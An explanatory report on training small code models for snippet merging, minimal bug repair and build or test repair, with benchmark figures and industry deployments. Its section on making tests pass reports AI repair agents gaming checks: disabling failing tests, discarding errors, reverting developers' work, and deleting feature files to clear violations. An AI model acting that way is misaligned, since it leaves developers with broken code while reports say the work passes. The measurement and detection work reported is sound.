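The new languages, C#, CSS, PHP and SystemVerilog, caused almost no loss. This makes sense, because merging depends more on finding the right place and copying accurately than on understanding the program. Both versions also performed well when the wording of the placeholders varied.

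The SFT model does much worse on the last row. *Diff-XYZ* (Glukhov, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark in which a model receives an old file and a unified diff and must produce the new file. This is nearly the same task as merging a snippet, but with the change written in a different notation. SFT made the model worse at it than it had been before any training, much as the SFT model struggled with unfamiliar kinds of bug in the repair experiment. The drop is more striking because the model may have trained on some of the benchmark's commits, which come from a filtered version of CommitPack. Claude 4 Sonnet, a general model from 2025, scored 95% to 96%, so the task isn't unusually hard.

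A company can avoid this failure by always supplying snippets in the right format. But the format might change without anyone realizing that this affects merging. For example, if the company replaces the large model that writes the snippets, the new one may format them differently. A team working without review would need to rerun its merging tests whenever it replaces that model.

### Six kinds of error

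Jiang and colleagues sort wrong merges into six types and give each type's share of the errors. The table below converts those shares into counts for the SFT model, which got 91 files wrong on the main test. The last column gives a possible way for a program to look for each error without knowing the right answer.

| Error | Files | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid output, such as a file cut short or a leftover placeholder | 3 | Parse the file and search for placeholders |
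| Snippet not applied | 8 | Compare the output with the original file |
| Snippet only partly applied | 28 | Look for every line of the snippet in the output |
| Wrong change inside the target region | 9 | The same search, which can miss errors in deletions |
| Right code in the wrong place | 5 | Check the neighbouring lines, if they occur only once |
| Changes outside the target region | 38 | Compare everything outside the region with the original |

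A program can easily catch most of the 11 errors in the top two rows, but a compiler would be little help with many of the others. If the model miscopied the tax rate in the example as 0.02, the file would still compile, and so would a file that had lost a comment or an unused function.

To catch side effects, the program must first identify the region the snippet was meant to change, the matching step at which Microsoft's rules often failed. Checking is still easier than merging because a checker can reject unclear cases. It could accept a merge only when it finds both edges of the region with certainty and everything outside is identical to the original. Unclear cases would then reduce coverage without letting a wrong file through. The model-based check that Jiang and colleagues used to clean their data, which tests whether the snippet explains every change, needs no reference answer either,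 though it would make some mistakes.

Penalizing side effects in the RL reward doesn't seem to have made them rarer than under SFT. They made up 36% of the RL model's errors and 42% of the SFT model's, but the RL model made more errors in total, so each had about 38 affected files. DeepSeek-V3.2 had about 74 and the untrained model over 300, so both kinds of training helped a great deal.

Long files give the model more chances to miscopy something. The SFT model's 38 side effects occurred in 1,637 files averaging around 3,700 tokens, or about one for every 160,000 tokens of output. At that rate, a 32,000-token file would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one. The model made such errors in 7 of the 51 long files (14%), so length alone could account for its lower score there. The RL model made such errors in about 14 of the 51 files, which suggests a problem beyond length. One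 possible reason is that SFT corrects every token, while RL gives a single score for the whole file, and that score is often zero when a long file goes wrong.

### Visible and silent failures

Such side effects occur because the model rewrites code that nobody asked it to change. Search-and-replace changes only the matched text, and if the model misquotes the old code, the edit fails visibly. But the editor can always save a whole-file rewrite, even if the model has dropped a function.

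In a forum post, *Thoughts on the apply model*, a Cursor user blamed the editor's whole-file model for deleting code and "adding random stuff", and praised a rival tool that used search-and-replace. One complaint isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but these are the errors one would expect when a model rewrites a whole file. Wan and colleagues report that weak models often omit code or make unrequested style changes when they apply an edit.

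The difficulty is that whole-file rewriting did better in Jiang and colleagues' test, where each model had one attempt in each format:

| Model | Unified diff | Search-and-replace | Whole file |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0% | 74.9% | 91.6% |
| GLM-5 | 64.9% | 90.5% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.4% | 86.6% | 94.8% |

The accuracy advantage of whole files over search-and-replace varies a lot between models. For GLM-5 it was only 1.6 points, and search-and-replace took about 13 seconds instead of 51. Search-and-replace might well be safer for GLM-5's unreviewed edits, despite being less accurate. Per thousand merges, GLM-5 would get 95 wrong with search-and-replace and 79 with whole files. But if two thirds of the 95 were failed matches, which is a guess, the program would stop those and let only about 32 wrong files through. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to choose a format.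 The tool in this test also tolerated differences in white space and indentation, which prevents some needless failures but could let a replacement be made in the wrong place.

In other tests, search-and-replace performed closer to whole-file rewriting or better than the unified diff. On the Aider benchmark of 225 programming problems, Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 solved 56.0% within two attempts when it wrote whole files, 55.6% with search-and-replace and 52.4% with unified diffs. Unified diffs also used the most tokens, because the model had to copy a lot of surrounding code to identify each location. These problems require the model to work out the edit as well, so the format accounts for less of the difficulty.

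Small models may have less choice of output format. Glukhov and colleagues gave models the old and new versions of a file and asked for the difference in search-and-replace form. GPT-4.1 produced a correct edit 95% of the time, while the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano did so 7% of the time. A specialised small model might learn the format with training, but it would not need to if it output the whole file.

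### How far to trust the 94%

The filter removed merges that the large models had failed, which could make the test too easy, but the effect is probably small. If the 516 discarded examples had stayed in, about 40 would have landed in the test set. Even if all of them were valid and the SFT model failed every one, its accuracy would fall only from 94.4% to 92.1%. Most of the discards that the researchers sampled had faulty data. The filter also slightly favours the large models in the comparison, since it removed cases they found hard.

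Removing the 12% of examples with inconsistent snippets matters more for real use. A large model will sometimes write a snippet that omits part of its intended change, and the merging model will have to handle it. The main test contains few such cases by design.

Equivalence accuracy can also miss indentation errors in Python, because it ignores white space. The RL reward uses the same comparison, so the model could get full reward for such an error during training. The SFT loss does include white space, and Osmosis gives full reward only when the white space is correct.

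Some of the differences between models are too small to mean much. The SFT model scored 0.4 points below Qwen3.5-397B, a gap of about seven files out of 1,637, which is well within sampling error. The comparison figures also vary slightly between publications. aiXcoder's product page, *aiXapply-4B* (2026), lists DeepSeek-V3.2 at 92.5% and the untrained model at 62.6%, rather than 91.6% and 65.1%. The main result still holds, that training on one task brought a small model close to much larger ones, but the scores are not a reliable ranking.

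The researchers also split the commits at random, so training and test files can come from the same project. A company with an unusual codebase will probably see a different error rate.

### Harder merges and the large model's part

Wang and colleagues used a harder test. They trained models of five sizes on 118,280 merges and tested them on 1,981 merges from other repositories. Two of the researchers had checked the test merges by hand. On the test cases taken from real commits, which had at least ten separate changes each, training raised the exact-match score of a 14-billion-parameter model from 40.2% to 67.0%. Its score rose from 55.9% to 86.1% under a looser measure that ignores formatting and exact position. Even by that measure, the trained model got about one merge in seven wrong, although it is over three times the size of aiXapply. The files were about as long as those in the aiXapply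 test, so the number of changes per file is a likely reason for the lower scores.

They then used these models in a *cascade*, in which a large model writes the snippet and a small one merges it. DeepSeek-R1 alone solved 67.6% of the Aider problems within two attempts. It solved 66.7% when the untrained 14B model merged its snippets, and 75.1% when a trained one did. The large model may do better when it doesn't have to reproduce whole files. But DeepSeek-V3 didn't improve, scoring 56.0% alone and 54.2% with the trained 14B model.

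A poor merging model can waste good edits. When the researchers paired DeepSeek-R1 with their smallest trained model, which had 0.5 billion parameters, the pair solved only 41.3% of the problems. In one example from before the training, a large model correctly rewrote two methods, and a 7B model merged them properly but dropped or damaged two other functions in the file. Aider's tests can expose such damage, and the models get a second attempt with the error message. In a codebase without good tests, the damage might go unnoticed.

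The narrowest training gave the best merging scores but not the best results in the cascade. When Wang and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of general coding data, the 14B model's exact match on the real commits fell from 67.0% to 66.2%, but the share of Aider problems it solved with DeepSeek-R1 rose from 73.3% to 75.1%. The gain is only about four problems, but most of the other model sizes also improved.

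### In the editor

aiXcoder had a similar surprise when it chose which version of aiXapply to put in its coding assistant. The SFT model had the better benchmark score, but the RL model did better in internal tests on the company's own naming conventions and code structures, so aiXcoder deployed that one.

In a one-week comparison in a deployment with 200 internal users, average merging time fell from 50 seconds to 1.89 seconds. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this would shorten a complete editing task by about a fifth if the other steps took as long as before. They also calculate that the company could remove one in five of its large-model servers, but they haven't confirmed this in practice.

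In the test on real development work, this RL version produced 91 acceptable merges out of 100, and GLM-5 produced 88 from the same files and snippets. GLM-5 had written the snippets during normal work, so the test included whatever flaws they had. Each model had one attempt, and a single tester judged each case. A difference of three in a hundred could easily be chance, so the result supports replacing the large model with the small one for speed and cost, but it doesn't show that the small model makes fewer mistakes.

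Both models made far too many errors for their edits to go unreviewed. aiXcoder's users see every merge as a diff before they accept it, and can undo it afterwards or switch back to the large model. Jiang and colleagues say one lesson of the deployment is to keep that inspection step.

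## Repairing a small bug and changing nothing else

Unlike a merging model, a repair model has to find the fault and work out what should replace it. Both kinds of model may also change code that was fine. In a September 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues measured how much code general models change unnecessarily when they fix a small bug, then tested whether narrow fine-tuning could prevent this.

### Bugs with a known smallest fix

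For most real bugs nobody knows the smallest possible fix, so it is hard to say how much of a repair was unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues therefore planted bugs in 400 Python functions, so that undoing them would be a known small fix. The functions came from BigCodeBench, a public set of programming tasks with reference solutions and tests. A program put one or two small bugs in each function, such as `<` for `<=` or an off-by-one list index, and they kept a function only if the bug made its tests fail. The functions average about ten lines, and half of the fixes change a single token.

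*Excess edit distance* compares the model's repair with this known fix. Let C be the buggy function, G the known fix and M the model's version. The distance d between two versions is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version in tokens. Then

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C).

Comments and layout don't count. Suppose the bug in `shipping_cost` is a `>` that should be `>=`. The body of the function has 15 tokens, so the known fix has a distance of 1/15, or 0.07. Now suppose the model makes that fix but also adds a guard at the top:

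```
if order is None:
    raise ValueError("no order")
```

The guard adds ten tokens, so the distance is 11/25, or 0.44, and the excess is 0.37. The study's other measure, *added cognitive complexity*, estimates how much harder the function has become to follow. Each new branch or loop adds to it, and nested ones add more; the guard adds one point.

Three developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. In pairs where they had a clear preference, they found the repair with the smaller excess distance easier to review 95% of the time. They preferred the repair with less added complexity only 73% of the time. But a large excess doesn't always mean a bad repair. In a separate check of 100 large repairs, about 18% of the clear cases were valid fixes of a different kind.

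Cassano and colleagues had earlier measured unnecessary changes with *ExcessCode*, the share of changed lines that the tests never run, averaged over passing edits. This works even when nobody knows the smallest edit, so it suits their 105 handwritten tasks, many of which add or change features. But it misses unnecessary code that does run. In the example above, every test of `shipping_cost` would run the line `if order is None:`, so ExcessCode would count only the line below it.

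### How general models repair a one-line bug

One of the study's functions has an off-by-one error that a one-line change fixes. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 that validated the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. This version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose repairs always passed, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

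Across all 400 functions, models with similar pass rates made edits of very different sizes. GPT-5.5 fixed 80.8% of the functions with an average excess of 0.30, while Mistral Medium fixed 80.2% with an excess of 0.13. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than both, fixing 91.8% with an excess of 0.07. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but more capable models won't necessarily make smaller edits. Extra reasoning made edits smaller for some models and larger for others, and in one family of open models, the 32-billion-parameter version had a higher excess than the 14-billion-parameter version.

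For unreviewed edits, the effect of the extra code matters more than its length. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the types of over-editing in 8,195 passing repairs by five models. In the largest repairs, the models had usually added broad checks and fallbacks, rewritten the computation, or both. *Contract drift* is more worrying, because the repair changes what the function returns or how it affects other data. For example, GPT-5.5 repaired a function that records processor use, but the new version wrote one JSON array to the file instead of one record per line. The tests passed, but a program that reads the file line by line would probably break.

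The published counts imply that about a fifth of all passing repairs had some contract drift. That figure is rough, because different models agreed only moderately on which repairs belonged in this category, and some of the changes may be harmless. But among repairs no larger than the known fix, the share was only 1.6%. This suggests that tools for repairing small bugs could automatically reject any repair that changes more than a few tokens. They would then fix fewer bugs, because some need a longer repair.

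A better prompt also helps. Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the end of the request made edits smaller in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting that the researchers tested. On average, excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, the instruction reduced added complexity by 27%, and Pass@1 rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort went from 0.30 to 0.16, still about twice what Opus 4.7 scored without the instruction. A stricter request can do more. When the researchers gave Qwen3-14B a budget of three lines, its excess fell from 0.123 to 0.024 and its pass rate stayed at about 79%. A team that only wants smaller edits should therefore try changing the prompt before training a model.

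*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also reports that models can pass tests without editing precisely. It tested nine models on making minimal repairs to programs that each had one to four planted single-line bugs, and measured *edit precision*, roughly the share of changed lines that the repair needed. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1% of programs with an edit precision of 39.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 75.7% with an edit precision of 71.8%. Showing the models the tests and error messages, and allowing up to three attempts, raised pass rates but not edit precision.

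Some of the unnecessary changes also broke the programs. The researchers examined a sample of failed repairs that contained some correct edits. In 39% of them, the model had fixed every planted bug but introduced a new one.

### Training on fourteen kinds of bug

To see whether training could make a model keep its edits small, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 4,141 programs with planted bugs of fourteen kinds. They tested it on those kinds and on twenty others, such as `any` in place of `all` or `break` in place of `continue`.

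The researchers compared plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the known fixes with three methods that used the model's own repairs: direct preference optimization (DPO), reinforcement learning (RL) and *rejection-sampled SFT* (rSFT), which trains on up to three of the smallest passing repairs per program. DPO and rSFT used eight attempts at each program, and RL used 16.

The last column of the table shows the change in the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a test of general programming ability:

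| Method | Familiar bugs fixed | Unfamiliar bugs fixed | Excess distance, unfamiliar bugs | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 points |
| rSFT | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 points |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 points |
| RL | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 points |

The excess distances cover only repairs that passed, so the tiny figure for SFT describes less than half of its attempts.

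RL left the model's ability to fix unfamiliar bugs mostly unchanged. The researchers repeated the comparison with exactly one bug per program and added the untrained model, which fixed 74.5% of the unfamiliar bugs. After RL it fixed 75.3%, a difference of about three programs in 400. After SFT it fixed 39.0%. RL mainly made the edits smaller, reducing the average excess from 0.089 to 0.024.

A plausible explanation for the collapse is that SFT rewards a shortcut. Every training answer reverses one of fourteen kinds of change, so the model can do well by finding a comparison, range or index that might be off and changing it back, without understanding what the function is for. This shortcut fails when the fault is `any` in place of `all`. The model's repairs of familiar bugs had an average excess of just 0.002, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. SFT also made the merging model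 worse at applying diffs in another notation, possibly for a similar reason.

The other methods start from repairs the model can already find in its own way. Training makes the smaller repairs more likely and puts less pressure on the model to change how it looks for bugs. This would explain why rSFT didn't collapse, even though it also trains by imitation. For unfamiliar bugs, the source of the training answers seems to matter more than the choice between SFT and RL. RL's main advantage over rSFT and DPO was that it produced smaller edits with no loss of general ability. Its larger number of attempts doesn't explain this advantage, because with eight attempts per program it still fixed 76.3% of unfamiliar bugs, with an excess of 0.030.

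SFT could still be the better choice for a team whose bugs are nearly all familiar. Based on the figures in the table, the SFT model fixes more bugs overall when fewer than about 29% are of unfamiliar kinds, so the team would need to know its share of unfamiliar bugs before choosing SFT.

The training settings may also have contributed to the gap. The learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, was ten times higher for SFT than for RL. The two methods often need different rates, but the researchers lacked the computing power to search thoroughly for good ones. SFT might have done less damage at a lower rate.

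### Rewarding small edits

The RL reward for a passing repair is

r = 0.1 − e,

where e is the excess edit distance. A repair that fails the tests or doesn't parse scores −0.2. In the `shipping_cost` example, the exact fix earns 0.1. The version with the unnecessary guard earns 0.1 − 0.37 = −0.27, so the model would learn to prefer a failed repair to a correct one with two extra lines.

This matters less when every bug has a known, tiny fix. Real bugs may have several good fixes of different lengths, so the same reward could teach the model to avoid some correct repairs. But the reward needs some penalty for size. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only correctness, the model fixed 73.5% of unfamiliar bugs with an excess of 0.189, compared with 78.2% and 0.050 under the full reward.

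*QiMeng-PRepair* reports a stronger version of the same effect. The researchers had models insert bugs into correct programs and then trained the models to repair them, in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing chips. They counted the repairs that passed and changed no more lines than the reference repair. On Verilog, rewarding correctness alone raised the pass rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 57.4% to 68.4%, but the share that were also minimal fell from 36.7% to 8.5%. With a penalty for larger edits, the pass rate was 68.7% and the share that were also minimal was 68.1%. The test bugs came from the same dataset as the training programs, so the two rates may not be as close on other code.

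One of their examples shows how a rewrite can add a fault. A function had to round to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, so that −14.5 becomes −15. The buggy version swapped the two cases for halves, which can be fixed by changing two lines. The model trained only for correctness replaced the whole function, and its version rounds −14.5 to −14.

RL doesn't guarantee that a skill transfers, either. After training on Python with the correctness-only reward, the model's pass rate on Verilog fell from 57.1% to 48.8%. With the size penalty, it stayed stable. RL's success on unfamiliar bugs may therefore come partly from rewarding the model for leaving code alone.

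The penalty in *QiMeng-PRepair* is also gentler than the one Zhu and colleagues used. In the best Python setting, it applies only when at least 80% of the model's attempts at a bug pass, and it removes at most 5% of the reward. A correct repair therefore always scores higher than a failed one. The penalty compares the model's correct attempts with one another, so it doesn't need a known fix. A team with good tests could in principle use it on real bugs.

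Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PAFT*, looked for a similar effect without RL. They lined up the buggy and fixed versions of each training program and doubled the weight of every shared token in the SFT loss. This worked better than ordinary SFT, even though most of a repair is already copying and the changed tokens are the hard part. On Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B fixed 5.8% at the first attempt before fine-tuning, 6.1% after ordinary SFT and 10.1% after the new method. The average passing repair shrank from 143 changed characters to 94 with ordinary SFT and 81 with the new method.

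The extra weight accounts for only part of the improvement. The full method also calculates the loss on the prompt and orders the training examples from small edits to large ones. With those two changes and normal weights, the model fixed 8.3% of the bugs. Giving the shared tokens four times the normal weight reduced the result to 8.2%, probably because the model then learned too little about the tokens that have to change.

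In this experiment, ordinary SFT changed the repair rates of three models on Defects4J by only −1.1 to +0.5 points. The training data was 1,535 fixes to a wide range of programming exercises, averaging about 17 added or deleted lines each. This supports the view that the collapse to 45.8% came largely from uniform training data, but the evidence is indirect because Yang and colleagues used different models and trained small adapters instead of all the weights.

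The studies report different results from prompting a model to make a minimal change. The prompt raised the share of bugs DeepSeek-Coder fixed from 5.8% to 8.3%, but made its edits slightly larger on average. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, a similar prompt made GPT-4's edits smaller on Verilog but lowered its pass rate by 13.5 points. Zhu and colleagues, who mostly tested newer and stronger models, found that the prompt reduced edit size in every case and usually improved correctness. Training for small edits may therefore be most useful when a team needs a small model.

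### What the training costs elsewhere

Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 32.6% on LiveCodeBench, which covers a broader set of programming problems. SFT on a few thousand small repairs cut the score almost in half, to 17.7%. RL left the score nearly unchanged at 33.2%.

Losing programming knowledge during fine-tuning can matter even if the model only ever repairs small bugs, because fixing an unfamiliar bug can require almost any part of that knowledge. A test of familiar repairs won't show which parts the model has lost. Narrow training can also affect a model's behaviour outside coding.

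LoRA adapters offer some protection because the company can switch the adapter off for other work, but that doesn't help with unfamiliar repairs, which the model has to do with the adapter on. With RL and a rank of 64, the adapted model fixed 79.7% of unfamiliar bugs, had an excess of 0.051 and kept its LiveCodeBench score. At rank 1 it fixed 73.8%, with an excess of 0.166. Zhu and colleagues didn't report whether an adapter would have prevented the damage from SFT.

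More varied training data might have preserved the model's other abilities. Cassano and colleagues fine-tuned models on 46,274 commits covering many kinds of edit. With detailed instructions, their 6.7-billion-parameter model improved from 32.6% to 48.3% on their editing tasks, and its ExcessCode score fell by almost two thirds. Their largest model kept its ability to write new code. Fine-tuning on code edits therefore doesn't have to make a model worse at everything else, but their training covered a much wider range of edits than training a model to undo fourteen kinds of change.

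### Planted bugs and real ones

On planted Python bugs, Zhu and colleagues' RL models made small edits and had a high repair rate. Only the small edits carried over when they tested the models on real Java bugs from Defects4J whose fixes stay within a single method. The 4-billion-parameter model fixed 7.0%, compared with 7.4% before training, and the 14-billion-parameter model fixed 14.5%, compared with 14.9%. The smaller model's passing repairs shrank from an average of 52 changed tokens to 35.

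The change of language may explain some of that drop, but the bugs are also very different. A planted bug sits in a short function that is otherwise correct, and in this study the prompt also described what the function should do. Someone reporting a real bug might say only that customers are paying too much for shipping. The model can't tell from the code whether an order of exactly 50 should ship free, so it could make a small edit and still get the policy wrong.

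Even among planted bugs, repair rates vary with how the bugs were planted. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* used three models to write its single-line bugs. On average, the models under test passed on 78.8% of the programs with bugs from GPT-5.1-Codex, but only 67.8% of those with bugs from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A repair rate from planted bugs is therefore a poor guide to how often a tool will succeed in a particular codebase.

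Findings about edit size seem to hold up better than findings about pass rates. On a harder set with multi-line bugs, some in files from real projects, GPT-5.5 passed on 84.3% of programs and Claude Opus 4.7 on 75.8%. That is the reverse of their order in Zhu and colleagues' test, but Opus again had the higher edit precision, at 77.8% compared with 60.9% for GPT-5.5.

All these repair rates also use tests to determine whether a bug is fixed. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* estimates that 1.85% of patches pass the tests in its dataset but are still wrong. If a project's tests were equally good and nobody read the patches, about 18 wrong patches would enter the codebase for every thousand the model wrote.

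## Fixing broken builds and failing code

Build errors are well suited to narrow training because the compiler gives the file, the line and the rule that the code breaks, whereas a bug report often leaves the model to guess what the code should do. The project's history also usually contains the developer's eventual fix, and running the compiler again can confirm that the error is gone. Examples are plentiful. *ComBench* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study at Google in which 37% of C++ builds and 30% of Java builds failed.

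But the compiler only confirms that the code builds. Suppose a Java method that returns an order's total in cents changes from `int`, a 32-bit number, to `long`, a 64-bit one. This line no longer compiles:

```
int total = order.getTotalCents();
```

The compiler reports a "possible lossy conversion from long to int". The right fix is probably to declare `total` as a `long`. A model could instead write `(int) order.getTotalCents()`, which converts the number to 32 bits. That also compiles, but any order above about $21 million would get a wrong total, possibly a negative one.

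Li and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 200 real build failures from four large C and C++ projects, giving it the error messages and every file that the developer's fix had touched. Its patches compiled in 146 cases, but only 82 were correct when people checked them. The compiler therefore passed 64 of the 118 failed attempts, or 54%, which makes it a weak filter on its own. These were hard cases from big codebases, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so the share could be quite different for everyday errors or newer models.

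One of the wrong patches was for OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections. The code used an error constant that didn't exist, and GPT-5 replaced it with a nearby one meaning "internal error". The developer's fix reported a bad key, which matched a comment beside the faulty line that the key was probably weak. With GPT-5's version, the program would have compiled but sent a misleading alert to the other end of the connection.

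### From build logs to training pairs

Google developed its build-repair model using DIDACT (Dynamic Integrated Developer ACTivity), a method for training models on the process of writing software as well as on finished code. DIDACT puts each activity in the state, intent and action format described earlier, and the model writes its actions in a small language called DevScript. Maniatis and Tarlow explain that a rename might affect dozens of places in a file, but the model can express it as one action without writing out the whole file. Google has used the same approach for reviewers' comments and code migrations.

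Google takes a snapshot of the code whenever a developer saves a file, and it keeps the log of every build. Johnston and Tang divide this record into *resolution sessions*, each running from the first broken build in a workspace to the build that worked. Suppose a build fails at 10:02, an attempted fix fails at 10:05, and the build succeeds at 10:09. The training input is the code and errors from 10:02, and the target output is the difference between the 10:02 and 10:09 versions.

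This produces pairs of real errors and fixes that nobody has to label, but the pairs can be misleading. In those seven minutes, the developer may have changed something unrelated or made the build pass by temporarily removing a call. We can't tell these cases from a proper repair just because the build succeeded.

The tool sends the model the current code and the build errors, and the model returns a patch with a confidence score. A program then formats the patch and applies heuristic filters. The team wrote these rules from expert knowledge and developers' feedback to remove fixes with common faults, such as security vulnerabilities. Johnston and Tang don't explain what part the confidence score plays. If the patch passes, the developer sees a button marked "Review ML-suggested fix", previews the change and applies or discards it. A filter could block the `(int)` fix above only if someone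 had written a rule for it.

### What Google's trial measured

In a trial that Google reported in 2024, a randomly chosen half of its developers had the tool for 11 weeks. They spent about 2% less time on each change, both while actively coding it and after sending it for review, and they submitted about 2% more changes per week. Google then gave the tool to everyone. In a typical month, about 34% of the developers who had a broken build applied one of the tool's fixes.

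Johnston and Tang found no detectable difference in rollbacks or in new failures from sanitizers, which are tools that detect problems such as memory corruption while a program runs. But they compared changes written with the help of a suggested fix to changes written without one, so the random assignment doesn't prevent bias in the result. If developers mostly accepted fixes in routine code, those changes would have had fewer rollbacks anyway, which could hide some harm from the fixes.

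The result is also weak evidence of how often the model was right. Suppose developers discard nine in ten wrong fixes, and tests and code review catch nine in ten of the rest. If one model's fixes were wrong 30% of the time and another's 3%, only 0.3% of the first model's fixes and 0.03% of the second's would be both wrong and merged. Rollback figures could easily be too coarse to show that difference. If the fixes were merged without anyone reading them, the difference between the models would matter a great deal.

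### Databricks' Quick Fix

Databricks, a data-analysis company, trained a small repair model on its own employees' mistakes. *The Power of Fine-Tuning on Your Data*, by Banchik, Chi and colleagues, is the company's account of the tool, Quick Fix, which suggests repairs when a block of code in a notebook fails. Databricks sells fine-tuning services, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

When a block of code first failed, the team logged it with the error message, the surrounding code and details such as the available tables. When the same block next ran successfully, they logged that version as the answer. They dropped pairs in which the code hadn't changed, since the error's cause must have been elsewhere, such as a missing permission. They also dropped pairs in which the code had changed so much that the user had probably rewritten it.

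They used the rest to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. On held-out examples, the original model scored much lower than GPT-4o on exact match, but the fine-tuned one scored highest of all the models tested. Putting five worked examples in the prompt helped less than fine-tuning. In a live test with Databricks employees, users accepted the fine-tuned model's fixes 1.4 times as often as GPT-4o's, and the fixes arrived in half the time. The version that wrote only a diff did best, so a small model can learn a compact edit format given suitable training data.

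All the published scores are relative to GPT-4o's, so the acceptance rates could have been 28% and 20%, or 84% and 60%. Speed may also account for some of the gain, because a slow suggestion can arrive after the user has fixed the error.

One example suggests that the fine-tuned model had learned something about the company's data. A query used the wrong column, `date`. GPT-4o followed a hint in the error message and changed it to `_event_time`, while the fine-tuned model chose `_partition_date`, as the user did. GPT-4o's query might well have run and returned figures for the wrong period.

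Databricks proposes to keep retraining the model on new logs, which it calls "never ending learning". Some of the logged answers will be fixes the model itself suggested. If a user accepts a wrong fix and the code runs, the mistake becomes a training example.

Replit, which makes an online code editor, also built its training set from logged errors, but had large models write and verify the fixes. It left out errors that the editor could already fix with ordinary deterministic code.

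### Lint warnings

Code that triggers a lint warning usually works already, so a bad fix can break it. *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at WhatsApp that fixed 11 types of warning. It used prompts instead of narrow fine-tuning. The model received the warning and 10 to 20 lines of code on either side. The system then ran the linter, the compiler and some tests on the model's edit. If any of these failed, the model tried again, up to five times. Developers reviewed every edit that passed.

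For one type of warning, about an unsafe Erlang library, the system produced 632 changes. Developers accepted 252 as they were, edited 312 before accepting them and abandoned 68. The published success rate of 83% excludes the edited changes. All the changes had passed the automatic checks, but developers accepted only 40% of them without edits. Most of the edits were minor, such as formatting and naming, so the share of changes that would have caused a fault is far below 60%. Mao and colleagues describe 52 of the abandoned changes, or 8% of the total, as "beyond saving".

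Success rates for the 11 types ranged from 9% to 100%, but they partly reflect how people handled the reviews. Fixes for one Android warning succeeded 31% of the time, partly because the system sent them to code owners across the company, who often ignored them. The 100% rate is based on 15 fixes to Swift code, too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 18%.

### Making the test pass

A model that repairs failing tests can also go wrong by changing the test. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, an agent that Google has run on failing tests since October 2025. It uses a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fine-tuned on Google's internal code and data. FlowAgent averages 21 tool calls per attempt, so its repairs aren't single-step edits, but they show how a bad repair can pass a test suite.

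| Stage | Code changes |
|---|---|
| Had failing tests | 2,567,829 |
| FlowAgent attempted a fix | 781,874 |
| FlowAgent found a fix | 421,818 |
| Developer received the fix | 295,508 |
| Developer previewed it | 65,069 |
| Developer applied it | 28,554 |

Developers applied 44% of the fixes they previewed, which was about 10% of all the fixes they received. Some of the others arrived too late, and some were correct, but developers typed them in themselves after reading them.

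A test on 195 failures before the launch is a better guide to accuracy. Three experienced developers judged 67% of the fixes correct. FlowAgent suggests a fix only after the tests pass, so about a third of the passing fixes were wrong or not quite right. In production, some fixes made the test system ignore the failing test, or wrapped the check in code that discarded its error. Others undid the developer's change. The team is adding a step to catch fixes that remove tests or revert the developer's work.

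A similar agent at Meta had a lower acceptance rate. According to *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025), engineers reviewed 1,285 of its fixes over three months and merged 405, or 31.5%.

Newer models also take such shortcuts. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted violations of project rules, such as printing to the console from service code, in 25 proposed changes. Claude Fable 5.1, working as an agent without a compiler, had to review the changes and fix any problems. The violations were gone in 100 of 125 runs, but in 44 of those 100 the agent had removed part of the new feature, usually by deleting a file.

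It did much better with a checker that located each violation and flagged any new file that disappeared. It then made a repair that compiled and kept the feature in 93% of runs, and it never removed a file. When the deletion check was switched off, it removed files in 17 runs. Wynter's company sells the checker, but other programs could also easily detect a missing file if someone had anticipated the problem.

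### Fixes that nobody reads

Many recent repair systems still have a person check each fix. *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* (2026) reports on repairs to the builds used for fuzzing, which tests programs with large numbers of generated inputs. People verified the patches before submitting them, and open-source maintainers merged 29. Three of the repaired builds had been failing for 449 to 510 days, so waiting for a person to fix builds can leave them broken for more than a year.

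Some products apply fixes without waiting for human approval. Nx's *Self-Healing CI Now Suggests What to Auto-Apply* describes a tool that repairs failed build and test tasks. A team chooses which tasks are safe to fix automatically. If the failed task passes when the tool reruns it, the tool commits the fix to the pull request's branch. A reviewer may still read the whole pull request before merging it.

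The closest match to a narrowly trained model working without review is in v0, a product that generates web applications. Vercel's *Introducing the v0 composite model family* describes a small model, trained with reinforcement learning, that corrects errors while a larger model is still writing the code. In Vercel's own test, 86.1% of the small model's output was free of errors, compared with 89.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the small model was almost 15 times as fast. An error rate of 14% may be acceptable for a draft that the user is about to try out, but it would be far too high for edits going straight into a shared codebase.

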